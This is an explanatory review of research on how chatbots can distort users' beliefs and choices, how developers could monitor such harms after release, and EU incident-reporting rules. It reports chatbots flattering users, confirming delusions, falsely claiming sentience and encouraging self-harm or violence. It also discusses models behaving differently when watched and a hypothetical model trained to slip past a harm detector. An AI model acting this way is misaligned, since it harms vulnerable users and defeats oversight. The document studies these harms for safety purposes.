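Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study whether conversations with Claude weaken people's control over their own lives. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values or does later, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation could have one of these effects. They distinguished three kinds:

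- Reality distortion potential: the model may leave the user with false beliefs. In a severe case, it confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgement distortion potential: the user hands moral judgements to the model, for example by asking it whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion potential: the user lets the model make decisions or take actions that depend on her values, such as writing every message to her partner.

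The researchers also rated four factors that might make these effects more likely: the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to the model, dependence on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority.

The sample consisted of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 on each scale as none, mild, moderate or severe.

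Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if there were 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 a day would have severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user.

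The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind. Software development made up about 40% of use, but less than 1% of those conversations carried such a risk. Tests aimed at personal subjects would therefore find more of it than a random sample of the same size.

Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing with the user. It seldom invented facts. In one group of conversations, users described glitches, coincidences and events at work as evidence that people were watching them. Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users came back with larger conspiracies, often over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. A test that contained only the first suspicion would have missed the later ones. In most groups with reality distortion potential, the conversations got worse as they went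 on.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, which they call actualised disempowerment. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some said they had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of it. In another 0.018%, users had typically acted on Claude's advice or sent a message it had written, then regretted it, with some writing "It wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are higher, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. However, they had only a handful of confirmed examples to check these ratings against, so some cases may be false alarms.

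The main ratings are uncertain too. The researchers compared Opus's ratings with 350 human ratings of 50 conversations. They matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would also be within one level of every rating except "severe", so the 96% figure is weak evidence of accuracy. The severe reality distortion figure represents about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to 1 in 200 of the conversations it saw, about 550 of the 1,140 would be false alarms, and a check of 50 conversations is too small to rule out such an error rate. Haiku's filter also caused some cases to be missed. In a separate check, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

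These rates are all per conversation, and the researchers did not link conversations by the same person. If everyone had 300 conversations a year, a rate of 1 in 300 could mean that nearly every user had one conversation in crisis, or that 1 user in 300 was in crisis in every conversation. A helpline number in the reply might be enough in the first case, but the second would require much more.

### A rise with no established cause

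Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues instead studied trends in more than 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential increased between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025.

The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the increase continued over several months, and a change in the model alone should have had an immediate effect. Conversations about personal subjects also became more common, but that explains at most part of the trend, because the rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback.

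Improvements to the model could even produce such a rise. Suppose 1,000 people rate a conversation one month, and 20 of the conversations (2%) reinforce a false belief. If the next model makes fewer coding mistakes, 400 people may stop sending complaints about them. If 20 conversations still reinforce a false belief, they would make up 3.3% of the remaining 600. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to a single cause, and their data don't support the claim that Claude became more harmful.

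### Why approval is a misleading metric

For each kind of disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues also compared the share of user ratings that were thumbs-up with the average for all rated conversations.

| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | Above average | Below average |
| Action | Above average | Below average |

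Users rated conversations with the potential for harm more favourably than others, and this held across topics. Where there were signs that harm had occurred, ratings were lower for action distortion than for reality distortion. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They often recognised action distortion because the user expressed regret, so unhappy users were more likely to be counted. They recognised reality distortion because the user had accepted a false belief, and users who believe, for example, that Claude helped them uncover a plot may be grateful for it.

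The result for value judgements is the weakest of the three. The researchers found no actualised cases of this kind in their main sample and no confirmed examples to check the classifier against.

Users rated whole conversations and didn't see a more cautious reply for comparison. A user might approve because Claude wrote a good message to his sister, without caring whether Claude encouraged him to think for himself. The finding is therefore weak evidence that people prefer to be disempowered, but good evidence that a developer can't use approval to detect disempowerment. If a user clicks thumbs-up, then sends the message and loses a friend, the developer still records a success. The thumbs-up signal in OpenAI's GPT-4o update had the same weakness, and experiments with simulated users had already shown that training on such feedback can produce harmful behaviour.

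Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, a separate model that predicts which replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would reward disempowering replies. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 artificial conversations in which a user sought validation or asked what to do, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged which ones supported disempowerment.

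The researchers used the preference model to select the top-rated reply from increasingly large sets of these replies. The share of disempowering replies among those selected hardly rose or fell as the sets grew, whereas it would have risen if the model favoured them. The model had been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why its ratings did not reflect users' apparent preference for such replies. But it didn't penalise them either, so a developer relying on it would need another way to reduce them.

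Whether it should discourage all of them is debatable. In one example, a tired user with a report due at 5pm hadn't eaten by lunchtime and asked the chatbot to decide what he should do next. One reply told him to stop and eat. Another gave the same advice but added that he knew his situation better and asked what seemed doable. The preference model scored the first reply higher (0.838 against −0.139), while the grader classed it as disempowering. Many people would prefer the first reply and not be harmed by it. The grader also sometimes classified replies differently for no apparent reason.

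### Chat logs from people who reported delusions

Anthropic's researchers had a large sample but knew little about each person in it. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied far fewer people in more detail in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Their Stanford-led team obtained chat histories from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. Some responded to a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by AI. The histories contained 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person.

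The researchers read the histories and developed a list of 28 behaviours to look for. A version of Gemini 3 then checked every message for them, with the three preceding messages as context. On a sample of 560 annotations, it agreed with the researchers almost as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.566 compared with 0.613, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people who talked for longer may have been more likely to receive them.

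The researchers confirmed that users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots often acknowledged the users' feelings, but in a small number of cases they encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them a third of the time. One user, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and felt obliged to kill its employees, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

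These percentages apply to 19 people whom the researchers selected because something had gone wrong. The researchers excluded histories with no sign of delusions and had no histories from ordinary users to compare. Chatbots might also flatter ordinary users, so sycophancy in 80% of messages may not be unusual. The study is much better evidence of what happened in these conversations than of why it happened to these users and not to others. Journalists had investigated and corroborated some of the events that users described, so the researchers knew more about the consequences than they could have learned from the transcripts alone.

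### Asking people instead of reading their messages

Researchers can ask people whether they feel lonelier after months of using a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and MIT, combined an analysis of ChatGPT conversations with a randomised trial. The paper studied affective use, which means using a chatbot for emotional reasons, such as to get support or improve one's mood. The researchers measured wellbeing with existing questionnaires on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. Problematic use covers signs of addiction, such as preoccupation with ChatGPT, withdrawal symptoms and loss of control.

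Transcripts do not reliably show any of the four. The questionnaires are also limited, because people may not recognise or admit that they are dependent.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial that also addressed the lack of a comparison group, by randomly assigning people to different conditions and following them over time. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start, so a later difference between them is probably due to the conditions. This reasoning applies only to the conditions that the researchers randomised. If participants choose how long to talk, and the heaviest users are the loneliest, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or they may have used it more because they were already lonely.

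Sharma and colleagues cite two other trials, Kirk et al. (2025) and Luettgau et al. (2025), that found no discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing from personal conversations with chatbots. The title of the second paper says that people readily follow a chatbot's personal advice. A developer that measured success by how often users took its model's advice could therefore record a success without having helped them.

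### What each design can show

| Design | People included | Effects outside the chat | Several sessions | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of conversations (Sharma and colleagues) | Claude.ai consumers in one week | Only if the user mentions them | No | No |
| Complete chat histories (Moore and colleagues) | 19 people who reported harm | Partly, from users and journalists | Yes | No |
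| Randomised trial (OpenAI and MIT) | People who agree to take part | Yes, from questionnaires | Yes | Yes |

Researchers can estimate how common a pattern is in ordinary use only from the random sample, and only for one company's product. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions so that other companies could repeat the analysis, but outsiders can't check the original results without access to the conversations.

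Chat histories from volunteers show how a problem develops over weeks, but the volunteers have already realised that something went wrong. Most of the Claude users who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation. People who still hold such beliefs have no reason to join a support group or donate their messages to a study of harm.

A trial is the best way to find out whether a chatbot causes harm, but it may be too small to detect a rare harm. If 1 person in 1,000 would develop delusions, a trial with 1,000 participants would have about one case on average, which is too few to show whether the chatbot was responsible.

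Researchers can also turn conversation logs into tests. *DelusionEval* (2026) made 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who had reported delusional spirals. It used them to test current chatbots for 16 behaviours associated with such spirals, and compared the results with what the original chatbots had written. The current models still showed these behaviours. The test catches failures that a single prompt would miss, but it places each model in a conversation that another chatbot helped to create, so it doesn't measure how often the new model would have let the conversation get that far.

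## How would continuous monitoring after release work?

The studies of real conversations were snapshots. One covered a single week of Claude use in December 2025, and another covered 19 people who had already come to harm. Developers have released new models since then, so the same rates may no longer apply. Continuous monitoring means repeating such measurements while a model is in use and deciding beforehand what to do if the results get worse. Researchers and a US government agency have suggested ways to organise this work, and developers already do some of it.

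### Linking usage to harm

Suppose a developer receives 40 reports of dangerous advice from users of a tutoring app and 10 from users of a symptom checker, both built on its model. If the tutoring app handled 4 million conversations and the symptom checker 100,000, the symptom checker's rate of reports is ten times as high (1 in 10,000 conversations against 1 in 100,000). The developer couldn't see this from the number of reports alone. If it also knew that 12 other companies had built symptom checkers on the same model, it could warn them before their users ran into the problem.

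*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes linking three kinds of data. Integration data show which applications and industries use a model. Application data show what people do with each application. Incident and impact data cover accidents, near misses and wider effects on society, such as changes in employment.

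These data are usually spread across different organisations. In the case of the companion app, the app's maker and the model developer each saw only part of the problem. A parent or doctor who notices a harm may not know which model an app uses. Stein and colleagues want governments to bring the data together, because companies have little incentive to share them and civil society groups can rarely get them.

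Most of the data they suggest requesting is mundane: the number of users, total use by industry and region, minutes of downtime, the purpose of requests (such as therapy or screening job applications), and how much a system uses tools such as a web browser. There is precedent for this in the UK, where payment companies already send aggregated data to the Office for National Statistics.

The case for the proposal relies on examples from other industries because nobody had tried it on AI. The US Food and Drug Administration links population data on medicines to observations by individual doctors, which helps it decide when to add a warning label or withdraw a drug. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. Investigations of transport accidents have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries, perhaps because poorer countries can't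 afford to carry out the recommendations. Medicines are also an imperfect comparison, because a pill stays the same for decades while a chatbot may change several times before researchers finish collecting reports about one version.

### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) asked people who work with AI systems what makes monitoring difficult after release. NIST published their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, as AI 800-4 in March 2026. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025, one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 attendees. The researchers sorted the material into six categories of monitoring.

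| Category | What it checks | An unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Noticing when performance declines |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Combining logs from many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Learning how use changes people's behaviour |
| Security | Vulnerability to attacks and misuse | Detecting models that behave differently when someone is watching |
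| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and rules | Tracking violations of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people and society | Recording harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Some problems affect every category. Practitioners lack trusted standards for monitoring, and one attendee said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, or who was responsible for fixing it. They also described high costs, a shortage of qualified staff and products that change too fast to check.

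Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors, the category closest to emotional reliance, may be underexplored. The category took up a larger share of workshop discussion than of the literature and raised a wider range of unsolved problems than the others. For instance, attendees wanted to know who is using a system, because the stakes are different if the users are children.

This is only weak evidence of neglect. The researchers counted individual remarks from the workshops but whole papers from the literature, so the two shares aren't directly comparable, and a few talkative attendees could have changed the result. They also stopped adding papers in June 2025, before OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress and Anthropic's researchers studied disempowerment.

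### A monitoring loop for one harm

Neither proposal gives a complete procedure, but a developer could assemble one from parts of both. The imaginary developer whose chatbot praised a woman for no longer answering her friends' calls, for example, wants to know how often this happens, whether a new model makes it worse, and when to step in.

The developer first defines the harm. Two reviewers would apply a word like "isolation" differently, so the psychiatrist writes a more exact definition: the chatbot encourages the user to avoid or distrust friends or family, and nothing in the conversation suggests that those people are mistreating her. The exception matters because a chatbot should be able to support someone leaving a violent partner. Two reviewers then apply the definition to the same 100 conversations, and the psychiatrist revises it until they mostly agree.

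Next, the developer uses an automated detector each month to search a million randomly chosen live conversations for the behaviour, and breaks the results down by language and conversation length. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, propose also breaking results down by age group, because a jump in session length may be healthy engagement in adults but a sign of unhealthy attachment in adolescents. To do this, the developer would have to know or estimate its users' ages, which means collecting more information about them.

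### Checking the detector by hand

In one month, the detector flags 10,000 of the million conversations. Reviewers read 500 randomly chosen flagged conversations and find 50 real cases. They also read 5,000 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations and find one real case.

| | Conversations | Read by reviewers | Real cases found | Estimated real cases | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 50 | 1,000 | 750 to 1,300 |
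| Unflagged | 990,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 198 | 5 to 1,100 |

The developer therefore estimates that there were about 1,200 cases and that the detector missed about 200 of them. Because the reviewers count real cases directly, the developer doesn't need the correction for false alarms that works badly for rare harms.

But the estimate of missed cases is based on a single conversation. In a different sample of 5,000, the reviewers might have found none, or three. The plausible range for the average number of cases in a sample this size runs from 0.025, at which the chance of finding at least one would be only 2.5%, to 5.57, at which the chance of finding one or none would also be 2.5%. Each case in the sample represents 198 unflagged conversations, so the number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 1,100. The detector's sensitivity is just as uncertain. The best estimate is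 83%, but it could be over 99% or under 50%.

Reading more conversations narrows the range slowly. If reviewers read 50,000 unflagged conversations and found ten cases, the range would be about 95 to 360. Reading them at two minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours a month, the work of about ten full-time staff.

Reviewers could instead concentrate on near misses, the conversations that the detector scored just below its cut-off. Suppose 50,000 near misses contain 180 of the 200 missed cases. Reviewers who read 2,500 of them would find about nine cases and could learn what the detector overlooks. But the upper limit on missed cases would hardly change. If they read 2,500 of the other 940,000 conversations and found nothing, the rule of three would still allow more than 1,100 cases there.

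All of this assumes the reviewers are right. If the one case they found among the 5,000 was a misread joke, the best estimate of missed cases would fall from about 200 to zero. A second reviewer should check every case found among the unflagged conversations, which would take very little time.

### Harms that don't show in the chat

The woman's sister may notice that she has stopped visiting, but the sister has no account with the developer. The developer therefore needs a complaint form that anyone can use, and staff who read the complaints. It can't work out how common a harm is from complaints alone, because most people never complain. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people don't report problems if reporting is burdensome or if they don't know they can. Workshop attendees also expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

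Complaints are more useful for finding harms that nobody has defined. If five families report that the chatbot urged a relative to stop taking medicine, the developer can define that behaviour as a harm and search for it. Reports from researchers, teachers and doctors can also reveal undefined harms.

The developer has to ask users whether they are losing touch with their friends. It could do this through a field study during an ordinary release, giving the new model to a random half of a group of volunteers and keeping the rest on the old one. Both groups would answer questions about their friendships at the start and again after six months. The study would not compare either group with people who don't use a chatbot, so it would not detect isolation that both models cause equally.

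One attendee at the NIST workshops complained that organisations can take months to approve such studies, even those exempt from the usual rules on research with people.

### From a result to a mitigation

Attendees also wanted "deviation thresholds", levels at which a change from the normal rate leads to a review or a correction. Our developer might decide that at 1,500 cases per million conversations a named manager must investigate within a week, and that at 2,500 the company must restore the previous model. It should set these levels before it sees the results, when nobody knows whose project a high number would delay.

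The rule has to specify whether the developer acts on the best estimate or on the upper limit of the plausible range. This month's best estimate of 1,200 is below the first level, but the true figure could plausibly be above 2,000. A developer that acts only on the best estimate will sometimes miss a real increase, while one that acts on the upper limit will investigate almost every month. As a compromise, the rule could require the developer to read more conversations when the upper limit is high and to change the product when the best estimate is high.

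Severity should trigger action as well as frequency. Williams and Scurrell propose escalating findings by severity, so that one very serious incident can lead to action when many minor ones would not. A single confirmed case in which the chatbot encouraged a suicide should be enough to start an investigation.

Finally, the developer turns each new kind of failure into a release test. It removes identifying details from the conversation where the failure occurred, writes variations of it and checks how the next model responds. It then compares the test results with live use. If the next model passes but reviewers still find about 1,200 cases per million conversations, the test isn't capturing the harm and the developer needs a better one.

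### What developers disclose

Outsiders can see only fragments of such a loop at real companies. For its 2026 review, Partnership on AI examined more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports from or about 13 organisations. The organisations, listed in Smith (2026), *Report on foundation model impacts released*, include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but not xAI, whose Grok chatbot produced the sexualised images of early 2026. The reviewers divided four practices into 19 activities and rated progress between 2025 and 2026 separately for the leading organisations and the rest.

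| Practice | Leaders' progress | Progress of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about use | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The first row has two ratings for the rest of the field because Partnership on AI's summary gives "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another. All the ratings describe change, so an organisation that started from almost nothing could make significant progress and still disclose little. The public now has more information than ever about what people use models for and how they might affect jobs, but it still doesn't know how often harms or serious incidents occur.

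Partnership on AI also found that providers prioritize feedback about security risks over broader safety concerns, an imbalance similar to the one in their incident reports.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release.

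Some of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers rewrote many of the questions and scored several companies, including xAI, for the first time. The new mix of companies can't explain the losses at companies scored before, which ranged from 2 points at Amazon to 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral, but the new questions might explain part of them. Some companies had clearly stopped publishing information they used to disclose.

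The index measures openness, so a company that monitors its models carefully but publishes nothing would score badly. Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into dealing with the researchers. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to collect.

### Letting outsiders in

Some of the index's questions cover whether a company publishes a process for giving outside researchers free use of its models, whether it offers them special access, and whether it discloses its policy on legal action against people who test its products in good faith. Such arrangements help outsiders test a model, but don't let them see how it behaves with millions of users. Reuel and colleagues similarly found that only developers can report authoritatively on matters such as the work of content moderators.

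An embedded evaluator works inside the company, ideally with the same access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An outsider who receives only the finished model also can't check whether the company's monitors cover every use of it, or how staff respond to an alert. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to do such work itself, but the history of the attack supports the argument. OpenAI's staff had received an alert two weeks earlier and let the run continue, which no test of the model would have revealed.

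Anthropic promised this kind of access in September 2026, and OpenAI soon made the same pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture are also working as evaluators.

Two disputes affect how much these arrangements will reveal, and the first concerns publication. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to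 publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

The other dispute is about independence. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator with a second, larger contract has more to lose from a harsh report, though payment doesn't prove that an evaluator will be lenient.

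OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but wrote that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

It is also unclear whether embedded evaluators will look at gradual harms to users. Anthropic asks for expertise in assessing the capabilities of frontier models and in the ways that tests can go wrong. That alone would not prepare an evaluator to recognise emotional reliance. Williams and Scurrell argue that the rules for accrediting outside evaluators should require clinical expertise and knowledge of how people develop at different ages.

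### Privacy and cost

In the worked example, reviewers read 5,500 private conversations to find 51 real cases. The other 5,449 users, some of whom were probably discussing an illness or a marriage, had strangers read their messages and got no benefit from it.

Developers can reduce this intrusion by using a tool such as Clio, and Stein and colleagues also suggest asking users to donate their data. But Clio's summaries leave out rare cases, and donors may differ from other users. A developer could tell users about the audit, let them opt out, and remove names before a small team of clinicians reads the text. If people in distress opted out more often than others, though, the estimate would be too low.

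The audit's main expense is reviewers' time. At Clio's reported cost, an automated search of a million conversations would cost about $500. Reading 5,500 conversations a month at two minutes each would take 183 hours, which comes to about $18,000 if reviewers cost $100 an hour. A separate audit for each of 20 harms in each of ten languages would cost about $3.7 million a month. A developer could spend much less by checking one random sample for all 20 harms at once.

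The largest developers can afford continuous monitoring, but a start-up with five employees cannot. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitored the AI systems they used. Even among AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, only 9% had a plan for monitoring after release. The company that hosts the model could run detectors for its smaller customers, and regulators could concentrate on uses where mistakes are most serious. However, Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives.

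### Competitive pressure

A developer that looks hard for harm will find more of it than a rival that doesn't look. If the developer publishes a rate of, say, 1,200 cases per million conversations and the rival publishes nothing, journalists will write about the developer that looked. Monitoring may also delay a release or lead to changes that users dislike. Attendees at the NIST workshops said that companies lack incentives to report incidents and that customers have little reason to pay extra for monitoring.

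Customers can push companies to disclose more in some markets. The three highest scorers in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored near the middle, and suggest that these companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top. If so, publicity can improve the worst behaviour without leading to much monitoring.

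Developers would find it easier to publish their results if they all had to measure the same harm in the same way. An industry standard could define the harm and the size of the audit, and an outside body could publish every company's figures on the same day. Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Tanjaya and Pratt) recommends developing such norms and exploring where policymakers need to set rules. The law now requires some disclosures, though many go to regulators rather than the public.

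### Incident databases and the news

Several public databases collect incidents involving AI. One attendee at the NIST workshops objected that which incidents get recorded depends heavily on news coverage. Reporters may cover a chatbot's part in a death, but they won't cover a thousand people who each lose a friend. Each database also has its own criteria, so their totals can't simply be added or compared.

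Williams and Scurrell cite Stanford's AI Index, which reports 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They consider these figures severe underestimates and think the rise shows that companies are releasing AI faster than anyone can check it. The rise could also reflect wider use of AI or more press coverage. The researchers note that the records overrepresent severe cases from large organisations in rich Western countries.

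Databases can still show that a kind of harm exists, which is enough reason to define it and start looking for it. Governments could also collect reports from people who would never contact a journalist. Stein and colleagues mention an ombudsman who could take reports of harm from citizens. Williams and Scurrell suggest borrowing from epidemiology and adding up many minor signals. A doctor who sees one patient withdraw from her family has no reason to blame a chatbot, but a health service that received 300 similar reports about users of the same app would have grounds to investigate.

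### When monitoring changes what it measures

Gasser and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper objection in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. People who know how they will be judged work towards the metric instead of the goal behind it. Volkswagen engineers, for example, wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. Gasser and colleagues argue that monitoring after release may likewise become less informative as companies and models adapt to it.

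The developer in the worked example could make this mistake without intending to cheat. Suppose it trains the next model to produce fewer conversations that the detector flags. The model stops telling users to drop their friends and starts telling them, sympathetically, that few people understand them as well as it does. Flags fall from 10,000 to 4,000 a month, and the developer reports a 60% improvement. Reviewers still find that 10% of the flags are real, which implies 400 cases. But among 5,000 unflagged conversations they now find five cases instead of one, which implies about 1,000 missed cases and a total of 1,400, slightly more than before. Only this hand audit gives the developer a reason to doubt the improvement, but a rise from one case to five could be chance, so it should read more conversations before drawing a conclusion.

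A model's parameters normally stay fixed during an evaluation, so Gasser and colleagues go too far when they claim that models learn from an evaluation while it is under way. The adaptation happens later, when the developer trains on the results or uses them to choose between versions. This gives the developer some control, because it can keep the reviewers' findings away from the team that trains the model, or use one detector for training and a different one for monitoring. But it would then lose some of the benefit of turning failures into release tests, or at least have to hold back some of the cases.

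The essay recommends using several metrics that check one another, having independent reviewers regularly assess whether each metric still tracks the harm, and giving every evaluation an expiry date. Under the last rule, our developer would stop relying on its detector after, say, six months unless a new audit showed that it still worked. Several metrics help most when they come from different kinds of evidence. A model can learn to avoid the phrases that a detector looks for, but training it to improve the answers in a field study that asks users how often they saw their friends last month is much harder. Those answers take months to collect, so the developer would still need the detector to notice a sudden change.

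## What monitoring and incident reporting does the law require?

The law does not require developers to audit their chatbots every month for signs of isolation among users. The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States concentrate on the most powerful models and on events such as deaths, serious injuries and cyberattacks. California has separate rules for companion chatbots. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

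### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. Article 55 requires their providers to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

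A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes, which Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* sets out:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
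- serious harm to property or the environment.

Draft guidance from the Commission counts hospitalisation and serious psychological conditions as serious harm to health, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. But the guidance is for a different group, the providers of "high-risk" systems, so it only suggests how the AI Office might read the same words here.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines, in days, for reporting incidents, which Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not. The code is voluntary, and providers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

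| If the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. It must report even if it only suspects, "with reasonable likelihood", that the model led to the harm. The first report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response, and the company can note what it doesn't yet know. It then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident.

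A company facing a lawsuit may hesitate to tell a regulator that its chatbot probably contributed to a death. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

### What the Code asks companies to monitor

Companies that sign the Code must monitor a model from the day it goes on the market until they withdraw it. The Code suggests collecting users' feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. It doesn't require anyone to read a random sample of conversations or estimate how common a harm is. To find serious incidents, companies must also check outside sources, including police and media reports, social media and incident databases.

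The monitoring only has to cover systemic risks. Every company must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider other risks, and the Code gives public mental health as an example. However, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

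A developer could argue that emotional reliance fails the first condition, since the much weaker chatbots of 2020 already raised the same concern. The AI Office could reply that better conversation and longer memory have made the risk far greater. The manipulation category doesn't settle the question, because it covers "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, not flattery that a chatbot learned from users' thumbs-up ratings.

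The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Companies don't have to report near misses by a set deadline, but they include patterns of them in their reports on actual incidents. A near miss may also require companies to revise the Model Report, which describes a model's risks and which they give to the AI Office when they put the model on the market. They must normally update this report every six months for their most capable models.

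### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. Under this law, the AI Office also supervises most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine records, question staff and order the company to keep data. Orders to keep data could be especially useful for gradual harms, since a company may otherwise delete old conversations before anyone knows what to look for in them.

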